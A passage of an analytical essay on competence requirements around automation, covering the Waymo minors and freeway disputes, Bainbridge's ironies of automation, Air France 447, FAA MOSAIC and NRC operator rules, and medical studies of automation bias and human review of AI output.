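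Waymo answered on 28 May. It admitted that minors had ridden alone but denied breaking the rule, which in its view stops minors from chartering a car but not from riding in one. Because ride-hail drivers had carried unaccompanied minors too, Waymo also invoked "unclean hands", the doctrine that people who have done wrong in a matter cannot seek a remedy for the same wrong.

The wording of the 2020 rule gives Waymo's reading some support, because a father who books a car for his daughter is the one who has chartered it. But on that reading the rule would do very little, since any child could ride alone as long as an adult's name was on the account. Waymo's own terms are stricter than its reading of the law, and Stoddard had told the CPUC that parents who book such rides violate those terms.

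CPUC staff were meanwhile reviewing Waymo's passenger safety plan, which the company had updated to expand in California. On 1 May they asked how Waymo kept unaccompanied minors out of its cars. Waymo described age requirements for new accounts, detection inside the vehicle, enforcement of its terms and what it does when it finds a minor alone. Groups representing blind people were among the supporters of the expansion, while San Diego's public transit agency objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys. Staff approved the plan on 14 August in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), finding that it was complete and that Waymo had answered their question. They did not report how many minors the measures stop, and the approval did not settle the union's complaint.

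A week later the commissioner in charge of the complaint set out the issues the CPUC has to decide, including whether the union has standing to sue, whether Waymo broke the 2020 rule, and whether the union's own drivers do the same thing. The last briefs are due on 23 December 2026, and a decision is due within 60 days after that.

The CPUC is considering separately whether to change the rule. In April 2026 the commissioner leading that review asked what further qualifications, reporting and safety measures a car should need before carrying a minor alone, once the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has approved it for commercial use. The commissioner was treating the car's ability to drive as settled and asking only what else a child would need. On 4 September, Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed rulings on other parts of the review and left unaccompanied minors to "a subsequent decision".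 No such decision appears to have followed by early December.

### Who is right about the risk?

Many parents in the *Chronicle* article thought Waymo was much safer for their children than a ride-hail driver, and preferable to a ride from a 16-year-old friend with a new licence. One mother said that when she had been drinking, it was better than sending her daughter home by bus at ten at night. Parents also wanted their evenings free, and some welcomed their children's independence.

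The union argues that a child alone in a driverless car has nobody to protect or comfort them if something goes wrong. It also argues that Waymo has an unfair advantage because it can take fares that the union's members must refuse. The CPUC could resolve that complaint just as well by letting human drivers carry teenagers. San Francisco's county transportation authority advised the CPUC to keep the ban because the industry was too new. The December blackout gives that view some support. One 14-year-old could not book a Waymo home from a shopping mall that day and spent an hour and a half on public transport, though her mother still trusted the cars.

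Neither Waymo nor the CPUC appears to have published an injury rate for minors riding alone. The evidence is mostly anecdotes, such as the Santa Monica stunt and the toy-gun incident that Neuman reported. These incidents suggest that some unsupervised teenagers take risks in the cars, but we can't tell from them how often this happens or whether the same teenagers would behave better in a friend's car. The union's exhibits include press reports about a Waymo that hit a child near a school and about a federal investigation into how the cars operate near school buses. Both reports concern children outside the car, and raising the minimum age for passengers would not protect them.

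To judge the age limit, we would need to compare injuries on these rides with injuries on the trips that teenagers make when they can't take one. The ban may prevent some harm if they ride with a parent instead, but it could cause more injuries than it prevents if they ride with a newly licensed friend. Waymo could supply the first half of this comparison from its Phoenix accounts, because it knows which of those riders are minors.

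### The freeway ban

In November 2026 California banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways because of how they drove, not who was riding in them. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident, in which a driver on Highway 280 filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

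On 11 November the DMV added a ban on freeway driving to Waymo's deployment permit, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions. It still paused freeway rides nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the faults (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

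The DMV did not need to act against anyone's driving licence, because a condition on Waymo's permit applies to its whole fleet. When a person drives into a closed lane, the state can penalise that driver, and other drivers are no more likely to make the same mistake. Waymo's cars share their software, which may be why three of them entered the same closure, and the fault could recur wherever the company's cars drive. The state has previously gone further with Cruise, a rival company, which lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

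A driving licence would not have helped a passenger keep any of the three cars out of the construction zone. A licence matters more after the ban, because people who have one can still drive their own car on the freeway, while a blind passenger or a fifteen-year-old must take a slower route or find someone to drive them.

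## Taking over when the machine stops or asks for help

A passenger in a Level 4 taxi does not need a licence because the car never hands over the driving. Many other automated systems do hand over control, and someone has to be ready to take it. This fallback operator may need more skill than a person who does the whole job, because the machine usually hands over control when the task has become unusual, and often with little warning.

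### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable. But they can automate only what they understand well enough to specify, so the operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

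Bainbridge described several reasons why taking over is hard, one of which is that physical skill can fade without practice. An experienced operator who moves a plant to a new setting makes few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly. A novice overcorrects, and the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the controls for a long time may perform like a novice again, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsiness.

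Operators also need to understand the process well enough to work out a response to a fault they have never seen. People develop that understanding by running a plant and seeing the results of their decisions, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants of the time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills.

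The operator must also know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who comes to the controls because of an alarm has to act before finding out what the plant is doing.

Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill than average and a lighter workload. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates a related point, that unskilled people cannot really monitor automation because they would not know what to look for.

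Bainbridge argues mostly from how people learn and remember, and did not measure how often takeovers fail. The argument applies best to complex processes that someone has to keep running. If the fallback operator only has to press a stop button, almost anyone could do the job.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

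The plane could still fly, and its engines and controls worked normally. None of the speed displays was wrong for much more than a minute. The procedure for this failure was for pilots to set a suitable nose angle and engine thrust.

Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The plane climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed, and less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected it was outside its safe flying limits. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. He had missed the events that caused the stall, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. The plane fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

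Both co-pilots held the licences and ratings the flight required, but neither had trained in flight for manual handling or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator, at low altitude, in exercises where they knew a stall was coming. The French investigators recommended that pilots regularly practise recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude, and receive training that takes them by surprise.

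The accident fits Bainbridge's account closely, but poor design also contributed. A display that suggests a nose angle to the pilot sometimes indicated that the nose should go up. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it stopped and started confusingly. The pilots got no clear message that the speed readings disagreed.

We can't infer from one crash how often crews cope with such a failure, but the investigators found that other crews who lost their speed readings had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure. These two pilots' licences showed that they could do the ordinary job. A competence requirement for fallback operators should also test whether they can take over.

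### The driver of a Level 3 car

The same distinction matters for Level 3 cars, whose users must hold an ordinary driving licence. Steering and braking are simpler than flying an airliner by hand at high altitude, and people who learned in conventional cars may keep those skills for some time, especially if they still drive manually on other roads.

Regaining awareness of what is happening around the car is harder than taking hold of the wheel. A driver who has been reading messages could put their hands on the wheel quickly and still steer into a motorcycle they hadn't noticed in the next lane. An ordinary road test doesn't measure how well a person regains this awareness, because the candidate drives throughout.

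A new driver and someone with 20 years' experience may have passed the same test. If takeovers are harder than ordinary driving, a state could reasonably require more experience or separate training before anyone uses a Level 3 system. It could also limit the system to conditions in which a poor takeover does less harm. For example, if the car drives itself only in slow traffic, the driver has more time to look around and the car can stop in a shorter distance.

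### When a machine can do without a rescuer

Bainbridge also wrote that whether a human takeover makes sense depends on how fast the failure develops and how easily the process can stop.

| Situation | Bainbridge's answer | What the fallback operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically | Little or no skill in the task |
| The process can run on for several minutes | A person can work out what is wrong and shut it down | Good understanding of the process |
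| There is less time, but some | A person makes well-rehearsed responses to gain time | Frequent practice on a realistic simulator |
| The process fails within seconds | Use a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs | No human could respond in time |

She added that nobody should build a process if its fastest failures would have unacceptable consequences and nobody can build a reliable automatic response to them. An aircraft in flight is a difficult case because it cannot stop, so someone or something has to keep it stable. Two American regulators have recently reduced their requirements for operators where the machine can do more of this by itself.

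### Simplified flight controls under MOSAIC

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a rule called MOSAIC (Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification) in July 2025. Its changes to pilot training took effect that October, and its new aircraft standards on 24 July 2026.

The rule creates a category of aircraft with "simplified flight controls". According to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*, the automation in these aircraft must be able to control the flight path and prevent loss of control "under likely circumstances, regardless of pilot input". If the automation works as intended, a pilot who pulls the nose up in a panic should not be able to stall the aircraft in those circumstances.

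The clearest change is for sport pilots, who hold a basic licence for recreational flying. They previously could not fly helicopters, but may now fly small ones with simplified controls. Under the FAA's draft circular, *Pilot Certification and Operations for Sport Pilots*, they need at least 30 hours of helicopter flight time, including 15 hours of flight training, 5 of them solo. The fact sheet lists reduced flight hours for certification among the benefits of simplified controls.

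Other requirements remain:

- The pilot must pass a practical test with an examiner.
- Every pilot, however senior, needs training and an instructor's endorsement for each model with simplified controls. There is no minimum number of hours, and the instructor decides when the pilot is proficient.
- A pilot who qualified on simplified controls must pass another practical test before flying a conventional helicopter.
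- A sport pilot may carry only one passenger and may not carry passengers for pay. Flying at night requires three more hours of training, ten take-offs and landings, and stricter medical qualifications.

An airline captain with thousands of hours still needs an endorsement to fly one of these small helicopters, even though they are supposed to be easier to fly. The pilot needs to know what the particular automation does and where it stops helping, which conventional flying experience doesn't teach. The FAA expects the skills pilots need to differ significantly between models.

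The agency also limits how far pilots can use this experience to qualify for more advanced licences. A commercial helicopter licence requires 35 hours as pilot in command of a helicopter, and hours with simplified controls do not count. This fits Bainbridge's view that people do not learn to control a process by watching a machine do it. The agency makes an exception for private licence applicants who take their test in an aircraft with simplified controls.

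The phrase "likely circumstances" does not cover unlikely ones, when a fallback operator matters most. The rules for sport pilots also require that the aircraft let the pilot establish a controlled descent if the engine fails, so the pilot may still have to handle one of the most serious emergencies. That is a good reason to keep the flight hours and the test. It is too early to judge whether 30 hours is enough, because the aircraft standards have applied only since July.

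### Reactors that do not depend on their operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes plants whose safety depends on what operators do from those whose safety does not in Part 53, its 2026 rules for new kinds of reactor. Plants of the second kind, which the NRC calls "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", may use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones.

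Section 53.800 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 10* sets five criteria that a plant's design must meet to qualify:

- The plant meets its safety limits without relying on human action to contain an accident.
- Its risk assessment gives acceptable results for every event analysed, again without human action.
- No function required for safety depends on a person in the plan that divides the work between people, automation and the physical properties of the plant.
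- The plant responds to accidents using only safety features that no credible human error could disable, and that would not credibly need manual operation if equipment failed.
- The plant needs no important human action to provide adequate "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection in case one fails.

The fourth criterion matters even if the plant can manage without help, because an operator could still do damage by switching off the wrong system. MOSAIC similarly requires the aircraft to prevent loss of control regardless of what the pilot does. This matters because a pilot's own actions can stall a flyable plane, as happened on Air France 447.

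The NRC issues a general licence, through the regulation itself, to anyone whose job may involve handling the controls of a self-reliant plant and who meets the conditions. These include passing the plant's exam before starting the job.

| | Individual licence | General licence |
|---|---|---|
| How a person gets it | Applies to the NRC, which decides each case | Holds a relevant job at the plant and meets the conditions |
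| Training | Programme approved by the NRC | Programme approved by the NRC |
| First exam | The NRC approves each exam in advance, then gives it or lets the plant do so | The plant gives the exam under an approved programme, and the NRC may attend |
| Re-examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval proposed by the plant and approved by the NRC |
| Medical examination | Every two years | No comparable requirement, but drug and alcohol rules apply |
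| Duration | Six years, or until the person leaves the job | No fixed term while the person holds the job |

Generally licensed operators must still be able to interpret plant data, judge an emergency, shut the reactor down, direct maintenance staff and notify the authorities. Their training includes handling the controls of the plant or a realistic simulator. Anyone who fails a re-examination must stop working as an operator until they have had any necessary retraining and passed a retake. The NRC can suspend an individual's general licence for misconduct.

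Every plant under Part 53, self-reliant or not, must also explain how its operators will get help from an engineering expert in situations their procedures and training do not cover. The expert must know the plant and have either a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence, but need not be on site. This means that not every operator needs the same expertise.

The plant's owner must ensure that the design keeps meeting the five criteria. A similar condition would matter even more for a machine whose software changes every few weeks, because an update could make the machine dependent on human help again.

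### Objections to the nuclear rule

The NRC (2026) received 915 comments on the proposed rule. Some commenters thought its requirements for generally licensed operators were too weak. One wanted these operators to hold a similar licence to other reactor operators and meet similar medical standards. The NRC replied that generally licensed operators do hold a licence, and that stricter medical checks are unnecessary because these operators have no role in fulfilling the plant's safety functions.

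Another commenter thought the rule was too demanding and asked why these operators must train on an elaborate simulator if no safety function depends on them. The NRC answered that the Atomic Energy Act requires uniform conditions for licensing operators, so it has to approve their training. That explains why the NRC must approve the training, but not why the training needs a simulator. The simulator may still help operators run the plant well and avoid needless shutdowns, but those benefits are separate from preventing an accident.

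The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, doubted that the new licence would save much paperwork. The NRC pointed to the medical examinations, applications and renewals that plants would avoid, and cited an estimated saving of about $2 million per plant.

The institute also asked for a time limit in the defence-in-depth criterion, suggesting that a plant could qualify if it needed no operator intervention for a set period. It mentioned both seven days and 72 hours. The NRC refused, because an arbitrary period would not show that the plant reaches a safe final condition without human help. A plant that met the time limit might still need human help later, but there would be more time to provide it. Much of Bainbridge's argument concerns people who have to act before they understand what is happening, and three days is long enough to bring in an expert. Such a plant could reasonably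 have less demanding rules for the operators on each shift if there were proof that competent help would arrive in time.

Another commenter asked the NRC to add "digital software/controls" to the approved ways of meeting the fourth criterion. The NRC declined, saying the criterion is meant to ensure highly robust protection against human error. Elsewhere in its replies, it accepted that an applicant may use automation to meet the criteria. Software can therefore help a plant qualify, but merely having it is not enough.

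Another complaint was that the rules focused on operators and overlooked how automated future reactors will be. The NRC replied that what matters is whether safe operation relies on the operator, in normal conditions and in emergencies, not how autonomous the plant is. A highly automated reactor may still depend on a person when the automation fails, while one with little automation may need no operator to keep it safe if its physical design lets excess heat escape.

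### Why a good average is not enough

A machine's average performance does not show this dependence. Suppose two driverless shuttles each make a million trips and complete 99.99% of them without trouble, which leaves 100 trips with trouble for each shuttle. Shuttle A stops safely by itself in 99 of those cases and needs a person in one. Shuttle B needs a person in all 100. If an untrained person fails in half of the takeovers and a trained person in a tenth, training prevents 40 accidents on Shuttle B but an average of 0.4 on Shuttle A.

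A safety record can also mislead if trained people helped to produce it. A low crash rate in tests with a safety driver on board shows how well the car and driver perform together. It doesn't show what would happen with an untrained passenger in the driver's place, unless the company also reports how often the driver stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

The better evidence comes from studying failures directly. A developer can disable sensors, cut communications and give the machine wrong commands, then check whether it still reaches a safe state. The machine also has to detect that something is wrong. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The Waymo cars that entered a closed section of Route 101 in November could stop, but this helps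 only if the car detects that it needs to.

What counts as a safe state also depends on the surroundings. Stopping is usually safe for a taxi on a quiet street, but less safe on a freeway or railway crossing. An aircraft must keep flying until it can land, so its automation has to do much more before the pilot's training becomes unnecessary.

Regulators could take this caution too far and require a trained person wherever they can imagine a failure. That person will be of little use if takeovers are so rare and sudden that training makes little difference. In that case, regulators would do better to require realistic takeover practice, restrict where the machine may operate, or keep it out of service until it can reach a safe state by itself.

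## Checking the machine's work: must the checker be able to do the task?

Someone who checks a machine's finished work often gets no warning that something is wrong, whereas a fallback operator usually knows when to act because the machine stops or an alarm sounds. An AI system's wrong diagnosis can read just as well as a right one, and the checker has to tell them apart. Many competence requirements are based on the assumption that only someone who could do the work can spot such errors.

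### Noticing, referring and correcting

Checking an AI system's work combines three tasks. Suppose the system drafts a clinic's replies to patients, and one draft recommends twice the usual dose of a drug.

- Someone has to notice that the draft is wrong. A receptionist might notice that it names the wrong patient, but to notice the dose they would have to know the usual one or look it up.
- Someone has to know when to refer the draft to somebody else. A nurse who is unsure about the dose can ask a doctor. This takes less medical knowledge than prescribing does, but the nurse must recognise the limits of their own.
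- Someone has to correct it. Choosing the right dose for this patient takes nearly the same skill as writing the prescription from scratch.

Correcting an AI's work can also take knowledge that no medical exam tests. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors revised AI-drafted answers to patients' questions. They found the drafts generally accurate, with occasional factual errors. Much of their editing adapted the drafts to local practice and patients' expectations, or made them shorter and plainer.

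People can also assess a case correctly and still follow the AI's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty, by showing them breast images alongside wrong AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where residents put the image in the correct category, they still changed the patient's management plan to follow the wrong estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, happened in only 4.3%. An exam that tested only their ability to read images would have missed this problem.

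### How far experience protects a checker

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects against it. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

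| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced groups of radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the machine's suggestions were right, but by almost 26 points when they were wrong. An employer who saw only the cases that the machine got right would find little reason to pay for experience. But even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

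*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. A real system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably not stay in use for long. A wrong BI-RADS rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings of those scans without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The result may differ from the mammography result because the kind of error was different. A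 false marking directs the reader to a particular spot, where an expert can see a normal blood vessel.

When AI misses a cancer, it leaves no mark for the radiologist to check. In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, radiologists read 60 test mammograms with and without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the set included 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in such cases the median reader found 71% of cancers without AI but only 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that the readers looked at these images less. They had the skill to find many of the cancers, since they found them without AI, but they did not fully use it.

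### When experts overrule a machine that is right

Experts also make the opposite mistake. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded 1,300 diagnoses clinicians made from ear images. The clinician's first opinion differed from the AI's in 499 of them. When they disagreed, professors then accepted the AI's answer 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%.

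The professors were more sceptical of the machine, but they were no better than senior residents at choosing when to overrule it. When professors rejected its answer, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents and 8 of 48 for junior residents. Some training seems to help a great deal in judging when the machine is wrong, while further seniority may add little, though the numbers are small. Overall, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

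*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found a similar problem with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first opinion even though the AI agreed with it.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the online recruits 76%. But the tutors also rejected more of the AI's correct answers. Across all conditions, the tutors were right 71% of the time and the online recruits 75%, so both groups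 did worse than the AI alone.

Without AI, the tutors in that experiment were no more accurate than the others, at 70% against 71%. Their training made them rely less on the machine but did not make them more accurate, so the result is weak evidence about people who really are more skilled. It does show the danger of treating a credential as proof of skill at checking.

The wider medical literature is just as mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 34 studies that examined clinicians' expertise. AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and experts more in two. Most of these comparisons measure AI's average benefit, which can hide what happens in the few cases where the AI is wrong.

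### Doctors and faulty language models

A language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer, whereas older medical AI often gave only a score or a marking. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice that one of the two groups received. Doctors in that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all 44 were licensed and had completed a 20-hour course on using AI.

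How doctors and models work together also matters. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found in a trial that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, though the model alone did better. Several of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the doctor's, listed where they disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this version with 70 doctors. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after giving their own answer, and 85% when they saw its answer first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted score.

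Among doctors who answered first, consulting the AI raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, lowered it in 12 and left 83 unchanged. Years of experience made no significant difference to the overall results. But almost all the participants specialised in internal medicine, and even the least experienced were residents, so we can't infer from the trial how a nurse or a layperson would have done.

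### Can an expert improve a better machine's answers?

"As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues make the opposite case in the medical journal *JAMA*. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), argues that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, doctors who try to correct its errors will probably make its answers worse.

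Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives reasons why doctors' oversight could make AI's results worse. People often override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. Doctors' own skills may also fade as they rely on AI. The essay cites evidence that AI is already ahead on some tasks. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while a group of 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 they were given from that set. Two of the four essayists have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

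Their main evidence about review is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

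Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the machine. This supports requiring checkers to be experts, but opponents of that requirement can use it too, because it implies that the checkers' expertise has to keep up with the machine.

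In more than 95% of the systems analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Few experiments gave people only the part of the work they did better than the AI. The losses are therefore mostly evidence about people who decide every case, and weaker evidence about a checker who intervenes rarely, for example when the machine lacks information the checker has.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Where people received explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. Where people received both, the combination tended to do better than either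 alone, though the estimate was uncertain. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them might explain the result.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied whether people received feedback. In their experiments, people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI assistant and could then change their answers. Without feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. With feedback, people relied on such an assistant only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that was always right. But feedback may be hard to provide in practice. A radiologist, for example, may not learn about a missed cancer until years later, if at all.

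Newer medical evidence only partly supports the claim that doctors make a strong model worse. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that doctors and AI together rarely got the full benefit of their different strengths. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies of doctors using language models. In two of them, taken together, these doctors scored about five points higher on diagnosis and management than doctors alone, but the likely result in a new setting ranged from a large loss to a large gain. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, AI alone scored 33.8 on five cases, practitioners with AI scored 33.6 and practitioners alone scored 29.0.

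Together with Everett and colleagues' trial, these results suggest that doctors are more likely to add little to a strong model's diagnoses than to make them much worse. If review leaves the diagnoses about as good as before, requiring it makes patients pay for a doctor's time without getting a better diagnosis. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4, so doctors may now find it harder to improve on their diagnoses.

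Doctors contributed more in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life decisions in intensive care. Thirty healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations. An estimated 85% of the ratings for AI drafts revised by doctors were 4 or higher, compared with 65% for doctors' own explanations and 53% for the AI's. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combinations of people and AI did better at creating content than at choosing between fixed options. It also fits the doctors' editing of replies to patients, where much of what they added was local knowledge.

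In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that higher scores in such studies need not mean better care. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. This is a good reason not to rely on written test cases when deciding whether to remove doctors or keep them.

### One error in 200

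A checker can catch most of a machine's errors and still make its results worse. Suppose a machine gets 1 output in 200 wrong. A checker reviews everything, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the good outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Good outputs | 9,751 | 199 | 9,950 |
| Total | 9,771 | 229 | 10,000 |

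The checker wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, and there are 199 good outputs for every bad one, so the checker rejects more than six good outputs for every error caught. Catching one error also takes about 333 reviews, or five and a half hours at a minute each.

The benefit now depends on what happens to the 229 rejected outputs. Suppose the checker replaces each one with their own answer and gets a fraction w of these answers wrong. The final number of errors is then

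20 + 229 × w

Without the checker there would be 50 errors. The review therefore reduces errors only if w is below 30 ÷ 229, or about 13%. This is the same as the share of rejected outputs that really were wrong, and it shrinks as the machine improves:

| Machine's error rate | Errors caught per 10,000 outputs | Good outputs rejected | Break-even error rate for the checker's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
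| 1 in 20 | 300 | 190 | 61% |
| 1 in 200 | 30 | 199 | 13% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3 | 200 | 1.5% |

Almost anyone with some training can improve the results of the worst of these machines, but to improve those of the best one, checkers must give almost perfect answers of their own when they reject the machine's answer. This is the strongest part of the *JAMA* essay's argument, and it holds even if checkers never get worse at noticing errors.

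But the person who notices an error doesn't have to be the one who corrects it. If the first checker refers all 229 outputs to an expert, the expert sees only 2.3% of the machine's work and can overturn wrong rejections, which removes most of the damage they cause. A clinic could then require full training only for the expert, if less qualified people can really catch 60% of the errors. The calculation also counts all errors equally. If a missed error could kill someone and a wrong rejection causes only a short delay, many wrong rejections may be acceptable.

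The 60% catch rate may be optimistic when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, said in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of cancers as cancers become rarer. Wolfe put the cancer rate at about 0.4% in a North American screening population, which is close to the error rate in the example. If rarity lowered the catch rate to 40%, 30 errors would get through instead of 20, and the break-even rate for the checker's own answers would fall from 13% to 9%. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the suggestions were wrong far more often than in the example, so the radiologists had more chances to become suspicious than they would with a good machine.

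Checkers' measured performance can also be much worse than the example assumes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. The reported figures imply that participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. At those rates, a checker would catch 19 of the 50 errors in the example and reject about 2,760 good outputs. People would probably override a more accurate machine less often, but they might then catch fewer errors.

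Experts did better in Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), *EduPanel*, a study of an AI system that scores teaching videos. The researchers planted 26 wrong scores, each at least two points off on a five-point scale, and warned the 12 experts that the AI could be wrong. The experts' ratings separated planted errors from sound scores with an accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The checker in the example would get 0.79, about the same as these experienced teachers achieved with fairly large errors that they could verify from the video.

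### Help for less expert checkers

With a good model's help, a beginner's work can come close to an expert's. In *Bridging the experience gap*, junior anaesthetists scored 71 for safety without AI and 90 with DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China, while senior anaesthetists scored 94. The scores don't measure whether the juniors would notice bad advice from the model.

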